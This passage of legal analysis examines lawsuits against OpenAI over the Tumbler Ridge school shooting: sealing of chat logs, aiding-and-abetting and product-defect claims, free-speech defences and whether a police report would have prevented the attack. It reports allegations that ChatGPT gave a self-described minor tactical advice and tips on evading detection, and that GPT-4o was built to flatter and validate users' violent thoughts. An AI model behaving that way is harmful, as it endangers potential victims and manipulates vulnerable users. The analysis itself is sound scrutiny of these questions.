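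The figure of 500 recommendations to seek help has similar gaps. ChatGPT could have made some of them in the same replies as its refusals, so adding the two numbers could count some replies twice. It could also have suggested a therapist at the end of a harmful answer. OpenAI used a similar count in the earlier suit by the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine, saying ChatGPT had directed him to get help more than 100 times, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). Such a count is evidence that the safeguards did something, but also that the software repeatedly detected signs of a crisis and let the conversations continue.

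The refusals could hurt OpenAI for the same reason. If ChatGPT refused this user 1,800 times, the plaintiffs can ask why that did not bring her to a human reviewer's attention. OpenAI can answthat a refusal inside a conversation is different from a flag that monitoring software sends to staff, and that models refuse plenty of innocent requests. The dates of the refusals would help settle this. If most came after the ban, OpenAI would have to explain how a user it had already removed could prompt so many refusals without anyone noticing. They would reveal more about what the reviewers knew, or could have known, when they considered calling the police if most came before the ban.

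OpenAI's figure for the drop in use is more persuasive because it directly addresses the allegation about the autumn updates. People don't usually threaten to stop using a product because it has started giving them what they want. Many users disliked OpenAI's new models that year for their colder tone, but this complaint followed a series of cautious replies, which supports the company's interpretation.

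The figure still doesn't show how much the shooter used ChatGPT before the drop. A 90 percent fall from 200 messages a day would leave 20 a day. If Follman is right about the exchanges on the day of the attack, she also did not stop completely, and a few conversations in the final weeks may matter more than hundreds in the summer. If she did move to another chatbot, OpenAI will want those records too, since they could show that she got encouragement or advice elsewhere.

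Corley may not be able to weigh any of these numbers yet. A judge deciding a motion to dismiss normally looks only at the complaint, and the counts come from OpenAI. Judges can also consider documents that a complaint attaches or quotes extensively, so OpenAI can argue that she should read the conversations in full. But in *Khoja v. Orexigen Therapeutics* (2018), the Ninth Circuit warned judges not to let defendants use such documents to replace the plaintiff's version of disputed facts with their own. Corley could therefore check whether the plaintiffs quoted ChatGPT accurately and in context, but a jury would have to decide whether 1,800 refusals outweigh the quoted answers.

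### Why OpenAI's grounds for secrecy failed

American court filings are public unless a judge seals them. OpenAI asked Corley to seal the passages about the conversations in the first amended complaints and in the plaintiffs' briefs opposing the transfer of the cases to Canada. A party that wants secrecy must give specific, compelling reasons that outweigh the public's right of access. The Ninth Circuit held in *Kamakana v. City and County of Honolulu* (2006) that embarrassment or the risk of more lawsuits is not enough on its own, so OpenAI could not rely on damage to its reputation alone. It gave three other reasons, and Corley found that it had not met its burden on any of them.

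OpenAI's argument about the RCMP investigation had some basis. Publishing evidence too early can influence witnesses or warn suspects, and in September Solomon had declined to discuss the conversations because the police were still investigating. But police who need secrecy can ask for it, and Corley noted that neither the RCMP nor any other British Columbia government body had done so. The province, itself a plaintiff, opposed the sealing.

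On the newer legal question of the Stored Communications Act, Corley found that OpenAI had not shown that the Act applies to ChatGPT or that the company could not consent to the disclosure itself.

The point about consent comes from an exception in the Act that lets a company disclose a message if either the sender or the intended recipient agrees. An email provider only carries messages between other people, so it cannot give that consent. But a ChatGPT user writes to OpenAI's own software, so OpenAI is arguably the recipient. If so, it could have consented to releasing the messages it said the Act prevented it from releasing.

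Corley ruled that OpenAI had failed to prove its case, but left open whether the Act could ever cover a chatbot. Other AI companies will probably make the same argument. The Act has no exception for civil lawsuits, and social media companies have long relied on it to refuse subpoenas for their users' private messages. If it covered chatbots, people suing over a chatbot's conversations with someone else could find it much harder to obtain those conversations.

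Corley dismissed OpenAI's third argument, based on British Columbia privacy law, as a "vague reference" to rules on how online platforms use personal information. The requests had been pending for more than a month, she wrote, and "no British Columbia entity or individual has asserted any privacy interest". While OpenAI was citing the province's privacy law in San Francisco, it was also asking a British Columbia court to review an order from the province's privacy commissioner that it produce documents about the shooting.

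Corley also thought it "particularly inappropriate" to seal everything when so much was already public. By that reasoning, Follman's sources helped to open the court file. The same reasoning could encourage leaks in other cases, since anyone who wants a record unsealed would benefit from getting some of it into a newspaper first. It probably made little difference here, because OpenAI's three grounds had failed anyway.

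A stronger privacy argument than the ones Corley reportedly rejected is that users may be less frank with ChatGPT if they think a court could publish their words after they die. OpenAI has not been consistent about privacy, however. In August, defending a different suit over user privacy, it argued that its terms "expressly inform users" that it may disclose their prompts to third parties, according to MediaPost's *OpenAI Pushes Judge To Throw Out Privacy Suit* (2026). The two positions can be reconciled, since sharing data with a business partner is very different from putting it in a public file. But arguing that users agreed to disclosure in that suit makes it harder for OpenAI to argue that their conversations are confidential in this one.

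Another federal judge, Sidney Stein, had already reasoned that ChatGPT users "voluntarily submitted their communications" to OpenAI, National Law Review reports. He was ruling in copyright cases in which the company had to produce 20 million anonymised conversations. His ruling concerned what OpenAI had to give its opponents, who could be ordered to keep it confidential, so it did not settle what the public may read.

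If the logs had stayed secret, the public would also have had no way to check OpenAI's defence, because the company's totals for refusals and recommendations come from those logs.

### What Corley released and what remains undecided

Corley allowed the plaintiffs to black out specific guidance on making explosives or other weapons, as well as references to third parties, whom the plaintiffs described as living people. She identified just one third party's name in the complaint from the province and the other public bodies.

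The plaintiffs had asked for these redactions. They also wanted to remove what they called "potential minor sexual content", but Corley refused because she considered ChatGPT's responses to a self-described minor too central to the cases to hide. So the public should be able to see more of the conversations than either side wanted.

| Document | Position after the order of 3 December |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's motion to dismiss | A less redacted version became public on 7 December |
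| First amended complaints | Plaintiffs to file them publicly on 8 December, with the permitted redactions |
| Plaintiffs' briefs against moving the cases to Canada | Plaintiffs to file them publicly on 8 December, without the complete logs |
| Complete chat logs (Exhibit 1) | Undecided |

The first press reports on the newly opened file, on 7 and 8 December, covered only OpenAI's motion, so Mother Jones had still published the fullest extracts from the conversations. The amended complaints will be the first good chance to compare those extracts with what the plaintiffs quote.

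Corley told the two sides to confer about the complete logs within seven days, by 10 December, and to file a single sealing request within fourteen, by 17 December. CP24 reports that she wants a "narrowly tailored proposal" for keeping the conversations about weapons and explosives under seal. That suggests she expects much of the rest to become public, though she has not yet ruled. The logs could contain names, medical details and other private information that did not appear in the complaints, so the two sides may find more to redact.

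Dow Jones, which publishes The Wall Street Journal, had also asked to join the litigation to argue for unsealing the records. News organizations often do this because both parties to a lawsuit may prefer secrecy. Corley denied the request as moot, meaning that her order had left Dow Jones nothing to argue for. She did not rule that the company had no right to ask, so it could presumably ask again if the parties propose to seal large parts of the complete logs.

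If the complete logs were published, outsiders could test both readings. They could count the exchanges on each account, see what ChatGPT wrote when it did not refuse, and check whether its answers became more or less cautious after the autumn updates. They could also see what the shooter had written by the time OpenAI's staff reviewed the first account in June 2025, although the logs would not show which of those messages the staff read.

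## The claims that ChatGPT aided the attack and was defective

Even if Judge Corley decides that OpenAI had no duty to call the police, the lawsuits could continue, because several claims are about the product OpenAI supplied to the shooter. The families' complaint in *Stacey v. Altman* lists eleven claims, according to Sharma. They include allegations, each requiring different proof, that OpenAI helped the shooter commit the attack, let someone it knew to be dangerous regain access to ChatGPT, designed the product badly and failed to warn people about its risks.

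### Aiding and abetting

Under California law, a person who knows that someone else is committing a deliberate wrong and gives them "substantial assistance or encouragement" can be liable for the damage. In *Casey v. U.S. Bank* (2005), an appeal court read the knowledge requirement strictly. Managers who were looting a company had carried cash out of their banks in unmarked duffel bags, and the banks allegedly knew the transactions were suspicious. The court held that the banks had to know about the specific wrong they were helping with, and that the complaint did not properly allege that they knew the managers were stealing from the company.

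The plaintiffs should find it easier to allege substantial assistance. According to the extracts in Mother Jones, ChatGPT advised the shooter on tactics and on how to avoid detection, and advice can count as assistance. A California law in force since January 2026 bars OpenAI and other AI developers from arguing in their defence that the software acted on its own. OpenAI can still argue that ChatGPT's answers made no difference to what happened.

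In *Fiol v. Doellstedt* (1996), a California appeal court held that someone who knows about a wrong and fails to prevent it has not aided it. OpenAI's decision not to call the police therefore can't support the aiding claim by itself. The plaintiffs have to show that OpenAI knowingly kept providing a service that helped the shooter.

The claim is weakest on what OpenAI knew. Canadian Press' *Family sues OpenAI over mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, B.C* (2026) reports that when Maya Gebala's family first sued in British Columbia in March, they alleged that OpenAI had "specific knowledge" that the shooter was using ChatGPT to plan "a mass casualty event like the Tumbler Ridge mass shooting". By writing "like", the lawyers avoided alleging that OpenAI knew about this attack. Sharma notes that the California complaints plead knowledge and intent on information and belief.

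The leading case on whether an online platform has aided its users' violence is *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023). The family of a man killed in a 2017 attack on an Istanbul nightclub sued Twitter, Facebook and Google for letting the Islamic State use their services. The US Supreme Court unanimously rejected the claim. It described aiding and abetting as conscious and culpable participation in someone else's wrongdoing, and found that the companies had merely treated the group like any other user. The plaintiffs had not alleged that the group planned the attack on the platforms, or even that the gunman used them.

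The family in *Taamneh* sued under a federal terrorism statute, so the decision does not control a claim under California law. But the Court relied on general principles that California courts also use, and Corley will probably take it seriously. The Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs can point to a closer connection to the attack than the family in *Taamneh* could, because the shooter herself talked to ChatGPT about killing people and it replied. But OpenAI banned her once its staff had read her messages, which makes it hard to portray the company as a willing participant.

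The plaintiffs' best evidence of knowledge is the June 2025 review. The eight months between the review and the attack do not defeat the claim by themselves. In *Halberstam v. Welch* (1983), which the Supreme Court used as its framework in *Taamneh*, the court held a woman liable for a murder her partner committed during a burglary. She had kept the books and typed the letters for his trade in stolen goods, but had not known about the murder beforehand. The court inferred that she knew he was committing crimes, and found that violence was a foreseeable result. By that reasoning, the plaintiffs would not have to show that OpenAI knew when the attack would happen, or that the shooter would choose a school rather than the mall she had reportedly asked about. California's model jury instruction is stricter. It requires knowledge that the other person was going to harm the plaintiff.

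A bigger problem is that OpenAI's knowledge and its assistance came at different times. The woman in *Halberstam* kept helping, whereas OpenAI had closed the shooter's account. If it really did not know about the second account, nobody there knew that the company was still serving the shooter. Any help ChatGPT gave the shooter before the flag also came without that knowledge, because staff had not yet read the conversations.

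The most helpful evidence for the plaintiffs would be proof that an employee had read a flag on the second account and recognised the user. They could also argue that OpenAI knew everything she typed because its software processed it, but the law generally treats a company as knowing what the people who work for it know. Treating a chatbot as one of those people would go well beyond existing cases. Courts sometimes treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge, so the allegation that OpenAI told banned users how to return could also help the plaintiffs. Without evidence of this kind, the June flag probably cannot support this claim.

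### Negligent entrustment

Someone who lends his car to a friend he knows is drunk can be liable for the crash. This rule, called negligent entrustment, applies when a person supplies a dangerous object to someone unfit to use it. It requires less than aiding and abetting because the supplier need not share the other person's purpose, and it is often enough that he should have known about the danger.

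The closest comparison may be *Delana v. CED Sales* (2016), in which the Missouri Supreme Court let a mother sue a gun shop. She had phoned the shop and asked the staff not to sell a gun to her mentally ill daughter. They sold her one anyway, and the daughter killed her father. In the Tumbler Ridge cases, the plaintiffs allege that OpenAI "re-supplied" ChatGPT, in Sharma's word, to a user it had banned for violent misuse. The ban is good evidence that OpenAI considered her unfit to have an account.

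The comparison is weaker on the question of supply. The shop's staff dealt with the daughter in person and had been told her name. OpenAI had cut off the shooter's access to ChatGPT, and she regained it by opening another account. That fits negligent entrustment only if OpenAI knew who she was or should have recognised her. In *Flores v. Enterprise Rent-A-Car* (2010), a California appeal court held that a car rental company did not have to research a customer's driving record before renting out a car. OpenAI can argue that it likewise had no duty to investigate everyone who opened an account.

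The plaintiffs can answer that OpenAI already had a system for catching people who returned after a ban, and that a company that has banned someone for violence has more reason to check than a rental clerk has with an ordinary customer. They would need to show what connected the two accounts. If the shooter used the same phone number, payment card or device, for example, a jury could decide that OpenAI should have caught her. The company would be much harder to blame if she used new details and gave no sign of who she was.

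Sharma also points out that it is untested whether a chatbot can be entrusted to someone at all. The traditional rule covers physical objects, and California courts have applied it mainly to vehicles. A driver can hurt people directly with a car, whereas ChatGPT gave the shooter information and encouragement. Corley would have to extend the rule to software and then decide that it covers a user the supplier had tried to exclude. The claim is therefore unlikely to succeed, although a finding that OpenAI told banned users how to return would strengthen it considerably.

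### Whether a chatbot is a product

California holds companies strictly liable for injuries caused by defective products, which means the plaintiff does not have to prove that the manufacturer was careless. People who never bought or used the product can sue too, because the state's Supreme Court extended the rule to bystanders in *Elmore v. American Motors* (1969), a case about a car that swerved into oncoming traffic. Not having used ChatGPT therefore does not bar the Tumbler Ridge victims from making this claim.

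Strict liability does not apply to services or ideas, however. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people consulted an encyclopedia, picked and ate wild mushrooms, and needed liver transplants. The Ninth Circuit, applying California law, held that the information in a book is not a product. But it distinguished navigation charts, which other courts had treated as products, and suggested that software that fails to do its job might also be a product.

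ChatGPT has features of both, because it is mass-market software that produces text people read for information. Judge Anne Conway faced the same problem in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a federal case in Florida that a mother brought after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. He had become attached to a chatbot on Character.AI, an app where users talk to invented characters. In May 2025, Conway ruled that the app was a product to the extent that the claims concerned defects in the app itself rather than the ideas expressed in it. In 2023, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, another judge in Corley's court, took a similar approach to social media by asking whether each disputed feature resembled a physical product.

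Under this approach, the Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs would do best to attack features such as ChatGPT's memory or the lack of anything to stop a user who kept asking about killing people. They would have more trouble with particular sentences ChatGPT wrote, which look like expression. Those sentences are also their most shocking evidence, so they will presumably present them as symptoms of a faulty system. If Corley rejects strict liability altogether, they can still claim negligent design, but would then have to show that OpenAI was careless.

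### The alleged defects in GPT-4o

The April complaints focus on GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024 and kept as ChatGPT's default model until August 2025. According to the Gebala complaint, as quoted by NPR, OpenAI built it "to accept, reinforce, and elaborate users' violent thoughts". Sharma summarises the alleged defect as a design that maximises engagement, validates the user and does not refuse reliably.

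There is good evidence that GPT-4o could be too agreeable. In April 2025, about two months before it banned the shooter, OpenAI withdrew an update to the model within days because it flattered users. The company later said it had given users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings more influence on training, which probably weakened the signals that had kept flattery in check. It also acknowledged that the update could validate doubts and fuel anger. Suits over GPT-4o, starting with the one Adam Raine's parents filed in 2025, also object to its memory, which carries information from one conversation into another. OpenAI wrote that memory could make the flattery worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a general effect.

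None of this establishes that GPT-4o made the shooter more violent. The Gebala complaint also alleges that the model did not direct users to real-world help. This is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's count of more than 500 recommendations that the shooter seek such help. The lawyers wrote that passage before they obtained the shooter's conversations, and they may have dropped or changed it in the amended complaint.

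To blame a particular design, whether GPT-4o or the autumn updates, the plaintiffs will also have to identify which model produced which answer. GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o as the default model in August 2025, although paying users could still choose the older one. A defect in GPT-4o might therefore explain the conversations on the first account but not those in the months before the attack. In her message complaining about ChatGPT, the shooter said that the company's new models were bad, according to IT之家, so she had presumably tried at least one of them.

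California has two tests for a defective design, both from *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), and a plaintiff can win under either.

Under the consumer-expectation test, a product is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary user would expect when used in a foreseeable way. California's Supreme Court limited this test in *Soule v. General Motors* (1994) to cases that jurors can judge from everyday experience, such as a car that explodes at a red light. Jurors might be just as sure that a chatbot should not help a self-described minor plan a massacre. They would be less sure how often it should catch a user who keeps rephrasing her requests, and OpenAI can argue that this is a technical question outside the test.

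The risk-benefit test suits the cases better. Once the plaintiffs show that ChatGPT's design caused their injuries, OpenAI would have to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. The jury would consider how serious and likely the danger was, whether a safer design was feasible, what it would have cost, and what users would have lost. The plaintiffs could propose that ChatGPT end a conversation after repeated violent requests, or that a certain number of refusals trigger human review. If OpenAI disputes that a safer design was feasible, the plaintiffs can cite its October 2026 announcement that ChatGPT would be able to end some chats, but they cannot use that later change to prove a defect.

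OpenAI could answer that a stricter chatbot would also cut off novelists, worried parents and people trying to talk themselves out of hurting someone. Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University, told NPR that overly strict regulation could make chatbots less useful to the people who need them. This is a reasonable defence of letting ChatGPT discuss violence. But if the published extracts are accurate, ChatGPT gave tactical advice to someone whose requests it had already refused, and the argument does little to justify that. Causation is the weakest part of the design claim, because the plaintiffs have to show that a safer version would have changed what the shooter did.

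### Failure to warn users

A manufacturer can also be liable for a well-designed product if it does not warn people about a danger they would not recognise. The plaintiffs must show that OpenAI knew or could have known about the risk, that it gave no adequate warning, and that a warning would have prevented the harm.

OpenAI's public explanation of the April 2025 update is useful evidence of what the company knew, but OpenAI may argue that the explanation disclosed the problem. A technical post on a company website is a poor way to warn a teenager's parents. By February 2026 OpenAI also knew that people were blaming ChatGPT for deaths. Two suits filed in December 2025 concern Stein-Erik Soelberg, a former technology worker who killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. The suits allege that ChatGPT reinforced his delusion that she was spying on him.

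In April 2026 Judge Richard Seeborg, who sits in the same court as Corley, wrote in one of the Soelberg cases that failure-to-warn claims depend on the specific risks a defendant knew about. Those risks may differ between self-harm and harm to others, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted*. The evidence from the suicide cases may therefore not be enough for the Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs. The allegations about Adams's death are closer to what the plaintiffs need, but they don't prove that ChatGPT was dangerous to others.

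A warning that ChatGPT might reinforce violent ideas would probably not have made the shooter stop using it. A relative might have acted on one, but Sharma identifies intervention by such third parties as the untested part of this claim. The plaintiffs would need evidence that someone close to her knew how she used ChatGPT, would have seen the warning and could have stopped her, and nobody has publicly provided any.

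### Section 230 and free speech

Technology companies usually cite Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 when they are sued over users' violence. It prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided. In *Dyroff*, the case about the social network and the contaminated heroin, the Ninth Circuit relied on Section 230 because other users had written the posts. It also relied on the lack of a duty.

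ChatGPT's answers are different, since OpenAI's own software composes them. Section 230 does not protect a company that is even partly responsible for creating the content. At a Supreme Court hearing in 2023, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that AI-generated text would fall outside the statute for this reason, though his remark was not a ruling. OpenAI could argue that its models only rework what users type and what other people wrote in the training data. That argument may work when a chatbot repeats a passage from a website, but it is much weaker when the chatbot gives a user personal advice about her own plans.

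Bot Mutiny and IT之家 mention neither Section 230 nor free speech in covering OpenAI's motion to dismiss. If the motion omits them, OpenAI could probably still raise them later. It appears to have used a free-speech defence in Florida, where the widow of a man killed in the 2025 shooting at Florida State University is suing the company. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports that she told a federal court OpenAI cannot use the First Amendment to shield its conduct.

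Goldman thinks the dispute is about speech. He rejects treating chatbots as defective products and asked NPR whether a lawsuit is "the right way to regulate speech", even speech that contributes to bad decisions. Courts have often taken a similar view of older media. In *McCollum v. CBS* (1988), a California appeal court rejected a claim that Ozzy Osbourne's songs had led a 19-year-old to kill himself. But the judges noted that Osbourne had recorded the music years earlier and had not interacted with any particular listener. ChatGPT replied directly to the shooter and could adjust its answers to what she told it.

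The First Amendment protects practical help with a crime less than it protects songs. In *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997), a federal appeal court let the families of three murder victims sue the publisher of a manual for contract killers. The court held that the First Amendment did not bar a claim for aiding and abetting. The publisher had conceded, for the sake of argument, that it intended criminals to use the book. OpenAI has made no such concession, so *Rice* helps the plaintiffs overcome a speech defence but does not help them prove knowledge.

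Courts have also not settled whether a chatbot's output is speech. In *Garcia*, Conway wrote that she was not prepared, at that stage of the case, to hold that it was, but she allowed the company to rely on its users' right to receive speech. The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, a free-speech group, supported an appeal. Its *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025) describes AI as a pervasive tool for communication and warns of "profound implications for free speech". The concern is reasonable, because a rule that no AI output counts as speech would let governments censor chatbots' answers about politics. Corley could avoid that risk by assuming that the output is speech and asking whether the advice to the shooter falls within an exception.

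The two defences could conflict. If OpenAI argues that ChatGPT's answers are its own speech, it would weaken the Section 230 claim that they came from somebody else. It could partly avoid this contradiction by relying on users' right to receive information, as Character Technologies did.

### Rulings in other chatbot cases

Other courts have so far given Corley little guidance on these claims. The main comparable cases stood as follows in early December 2026.

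| Case | Subject | Latest reported position |
|---|---|---|
| *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, federal court in Florida | Suicide of a 14-year-old | Most claims survived a motion to dismiss in May 2025; in settlement talks in April 2026 |
| *Raine v. OpenAI*, state court in San Francisco | Suicide of a 16-year-old | Pending, in a coordinated group of cases |
| Suit by the estate of Suzanne Adams, same state court | Killing of a user's mother | Pending, in the same group |
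| Suit by the estate of Stein-Erik Soelberg, federal court in San Francisco | The user's suicide after that killing | Judge refused to dismiss or pause it on 13 April 2026 |
| Florida State University shooting suits, federal court in Florida | Mass shooting by a ChatGPT user | OpenAI sought dismissal in September 2026; no reported ruling |
| Florida's suit against OpenAI and Altman | Alleged failure to warn users, and misleading marketing | Pending since June 2026 |

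*Garcia* is the only one of these cases in which a judge has ruled on whether a chatbot is a product, and on the speech defence. Conway also let a claim for aiding and abetting proceed against Google, because its alleged internal warnings suggested that it knew it was supporting dangerous technology. This does not solve the Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs' problem, because the alleged knowledge was of a defective product, not of a user's plan to kill people. Conway was applying Florida law at an early stage of the case, and Corley does not have to follow her. A settlement would prevent an appeal court from reviewing her ruling.

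A California judge's decision on the same questions would carry more weight with her. The *Raine* and Adams suits could produce one. They are part of a coordinated proceeding over GPT-4o, with cases from Los Angeles, San Francisco, Alameda and San Diego, according to Tech Justice Law's *Case Update*. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) reports that the proceeding began with twelve cases in February 2026. The Raines and the bank acting for Adams's estate had opposed coordination, and the order coordinating the cases also paused them until a judge took over. When KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* (2026) appeared on 1 December, the families were still disputing whether the law can hold OpenAI responsible.

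The Adams suit is the most important one to follow because Adams, like the victims in Tumbler Ridge, was not the user, and her estate has to connect ChatGPT's answers to someone else's decision to kill. An important difference is that the plaintiffs in that case say ChatGPT persuaded Soelberg of something false about his mother, whereas the Tumbler Ridge shooter already had violent fantasies, and ChatGPT allegedly encouraged her and helped her with them.

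OpenAI asked Seeborg to dismiss or pause the Soelberg estate's suit because of the similar case in state court. He refused because the two suits might depend on different facts, according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. He did not decide whether ChatGPT was defective, but his ruling suggests that OpenAI would struggle to pause the Tumbler Ridge cases until the state court decides *Raine* and the Adams suit.

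The Florida State University suits could produce the first ruling on a chatbot company's liability for a mass shooting. Law360 reported in September that OpenAI's defence is that it could not have known the gunman's plans. If OpenAI wins on that argument, the decision may not help it much against the Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs, who can point to the June 2025 review. A ruling that chatbots are not products, or that their answers are protected speech, would help it more, though Corley could still disagree.

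Florida was the first state to sue OpenAI, Bond reports. Its attorney general is also running a criminal investigation into the company over the university shooting. Eight more states sued in October. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), they filed separately but used the same outside lawyers, and their complaints share large identical passages. The number of states is therefore a poor measure of how strong the legal theories are. A state can also seek penalties for misleading consumers without proving that ChatGPT caused a particular killing, so even if Florida won, the Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs would still have to prove causation, the hardest part of their case.

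## Whether a report to police would have prevented the attack

John Rice, the plaintiffs' lead lawyer in Canada, calls the attack "specific, predictable and preventable", according to CFJC Today. Even if OpenAI had a duty to call the police in June 2025 and failed to do so, the plaintiffs can recover damages for that failure only if they prove that it caused their harm. They therefore have to show what the police would probably have done with the information.

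### The two parts of causation

California's model jury instructions require the defendant's conduct to be a "substantial factor" in the harm, and conduct is not a substantial factor if the same harm would have occurred without it. Jurors would therefore have to decide whether a report to police by OpenAI would probably have stopped the attack.

In *Dumas v. Cooney* (1991), a case about a late cancer diagnosis, a California appeal court refused to compensate a patient for a lost chance of a better outcome. Under that approach, the plaintiffs lose this part of their case if a report would have had a 40 percent chance of preventing the shooting, but can recover in full if the chance was 60 percent.

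*Saelzler v. Advanced Group 400* (2001) shows how strict the requirement to prove causation can be. Unknown men attacked a delivery worker at an apartment complex with broken gates and a long record of crime. The California Supreme Court assumed that the owners should have provided better security but still rejected her suit, because she could not show that guards or working gates would have kept her attackers out. The Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs are in a better position because they know who the attacker was, where she lived and what the police already knew about her.

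Causation can also fail if a later event was so unexpected that courts treat it, rather than the defendant's conduct, as the legal cause. The shooter's decision to kill is the obvious candidate, but a crime generally has this effect only if the defendant could not reasonably have foreseen it. OpenAI would struggle to argue that it could not have foreseen violence by a user whom its staff had reviewed for possible violence.

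The decisions that police and judges would have had to make are a bigger obstacle. In *State Department of State Hospitals v. Superior Court* (2015), officials assigned one expert instead of the required two to assess whether a convicted rapist belonged in a secure hospital. The state released him, and within days he killed a 15-year-old girl. The California Supreme Court rejected her sister's claim on the allegations alone. A second expert would have had to disagree with the first, further experts might have had to assess him, and then a prosecutor would have had to bring a case and a jury agree to confine him. The court considered that sequence too speculative.

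OpenAI can make the same argument about a report to the RCMP. The plaintiffs answer that police can visit a house or remove guns without anything like a jury's approval, and that several different police responses might have prevented the attack.

### What the RCMP already knew

By June 2025, the police knew the shooter well. Global News' *Calls for more information on mental health, gun history of Tumbler Ridge* (2026) reports that officers had visited several times over her mental health and had sometimes taken her into custody for assessment. She had spent weeks in hospital in 2023. The last visit, over concerns that included self-harm, was in spring 2025, shortly before OpenAI banned her account.

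Police also knew there had been guns in the home. Global News reported in the week of the attack that officers had seized some under the Criminal Code "a couple of years ago" and returned them after a successful court petition. The shooter could not lawfully own guns. Her minor's licence, which had let her borrow ordinary guns for approved purposes, expired in 2024. Her mother had a valid licence and, according to Medicine Hat News (2026), posted a photograph of about half a dozen guns in August 2024.

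OpenAI can use this history to argue that a report would have changed little, because officers already knew that a seriously ill teenager lived in a house with guns. But the known concerns were mostly about her mental health and the danger to herself, while the ChatGPT conversations reportedly involved killing strangers in a mall. OpenAI's reviewers presumably did not know about the hospital stay or the seized guns. Either set of facts might have seemed inconclusive alone, but an officer with both would have had much more reason to act. This is probably the plaintiffs' best argument on causation.

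### What a report could have set off

OpenAI would first have had to identify the user and send the information to Canada, perhaps through the FBI. That looks manageable, since the company linked her to the account soon after the attack. A local officer who looked up her name would then have found the earlier visits.

One option for the police would have been British Columbia's Mental Health Act, which lets an officer take someone to be examined if the person appears to have a mental disorder and is acting in a way likely to endanger themselves or others. The officer can rely on information from others, so a report from OpenAI could have counted. But a doctor would have had to decide whether the attacker met the legal test for being kept in hospital, and a short admission in June would have ended long before the attack in February.

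Removing the guns could have had a longer effect. Under the Criminal Code, police can get a warrant to search for and seize weapons if there are reasonable grounds to believe that someone's possession of them endangers that person or others. In an emergency, they can do this without a warrant. They then have 30 days to ask for a hearing, at which a judge can order the guns forfeited and ban the person from having any for up to five years. Since December 2023, members of the public have also been able to ask a court for an emergency ban of up to 30 days.

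The mother's licence complicates this, because she could lawfully keep guns that her child could not. Canadian courts can ban one person from having weapons and restrict how someone living with them keeps theirs. Even without a court order, officers could have shown the mother what OpenAI had found and asked her to store the guns elsewhere. She might have refused, though most parents in her position would take such a message seriously.

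None of these measures was certain to last. Elenore Sturko, a provincial legislator and former RCMP officer, told CJDC-TV that people have a legal right to apply for the return of guns that police confiscate. Someone had already applied successfully in this case.

An American tip about online conversations can lead to police action in a small Canadian community, but prosecution can be slow. In July 2025, police in Louisville, Kentucky, learned of alleged school-shooting threats by a local 15-year-old who had been talking online to a youth in Sooke, British Columbia. B.C. RCMP's *Alleged threats of school shooting* (2026) announced a charge against one youth more than eight months later, which is as long as the whole period between OpenAI's ban and the Tumbler Ridge attack. Police can usually visit someone or seize weapons much sooner.

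A case in Georgia is less encouraging. In 2023 the FBI passed on a tip about online threats to attack a school, and sheriff's officers interviewed a 13-year-old boy and his father. The father said he had hunting guns but did not let the boy use them unsupervised. The officers closed the case for lack of evidence. Sixteen months later, prosecutors charged the boy with killing four people at his high school. In *Tarasoff*, too, the therapist had called the police, who questioned the patient and let him go before the killing.

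Each step between a police report and preventing the attack could have been likely, and the full sequence still unlikely. As an illustration, suppose the police had to identify the shooter, visit her, find grounds to remove the guns and keep them away until February, and each step had an 80 percent chance of following from the one before. The chance of all four would be about 41 percent, too low for the plaintiffs. Other ways a report could have prevented the attack would raise the overall chance. The visit might have frightened her, for instance, or led her mother to search her room.

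Another police visit could also have backfired. According to the FBI, the shooter became angrier and more suicidal after an earlier stay in an institution, which followed a fire she set in her room. Another visit might have taught her to hide her plans better. On the present evidence, a report would very probably have led police to visit her and lowered the risk of an attack. Whether it would more likely than not have prevented the attack depends heavily on where the guns came from.

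### Whether the shooter used a returned gun

Three days after the attack, B.C. RCMP's *Investigative update on Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026) said that officers had never seized the main weapon they believed the shooter used at the school and did not know where it came from. Police also said they had never seized the gun they believed she used at home.

Later American court documents differ from this account. The Canadian Press' *FBI documents on Tumbler Ridge murders reveal gaps in Canadian gun control* (2026) describes chats in which the shooter allegedly planned to use a gun that police had confiscated and returned. In November, Global News' *Court filing claims RCMP allegedly returned gun later used in Tumbler Ridge* reported an allegation that she used such a gun in the attack.

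Neither version is conclusive. The RCMP had the weapons, but it spoke at an early stage and had already corrected its description of one of them. The chats record what the shooter said she intended, but she had several guns and could have changed her mind. The November claim is an allegation in a court filing, and no court has ruled on it.

Both could be right. Officers found a second gun at the school, and in February they were still trying to trace it. If the filing refers to that gun, the main weapon might be one the police had never seized. A gun altered after its return could also be hard to match to an old record, especially since Canada has no national register of ordinary rifles.

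The RCMP does not appear to have corrected or confirmed its February statement. In a letter of 23 September, its commissioner, Mike Duheme, wrote that information about the guns would stay secret during the investigation, according to The Canadian Press' *RCMP boss Duheme says it's still too soon to release details* (2026). Police seized guns from the home, their owner got them back through a court, and officers recovered two guns at the school, but it has not been established that a returned gun killed anyone.

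The date police returned the guns matters almost as much. A relative told The Globe and Mail that the family got them back about a month before the attack. If so, police still held the guns in June 2025, and a report from OpenAI would have given police a strong reason to oppose the petition. If the family already had the guns by June, police would have needed grounds to take them again.

If the main weapon did not come from the family's safe, emptying the safe might not have stopped the shooter. The plaintiffs would then have to argue that a search would have found the weapon, or that police attention would have disrupted the plan in some other way.

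### The Bryant prosecution

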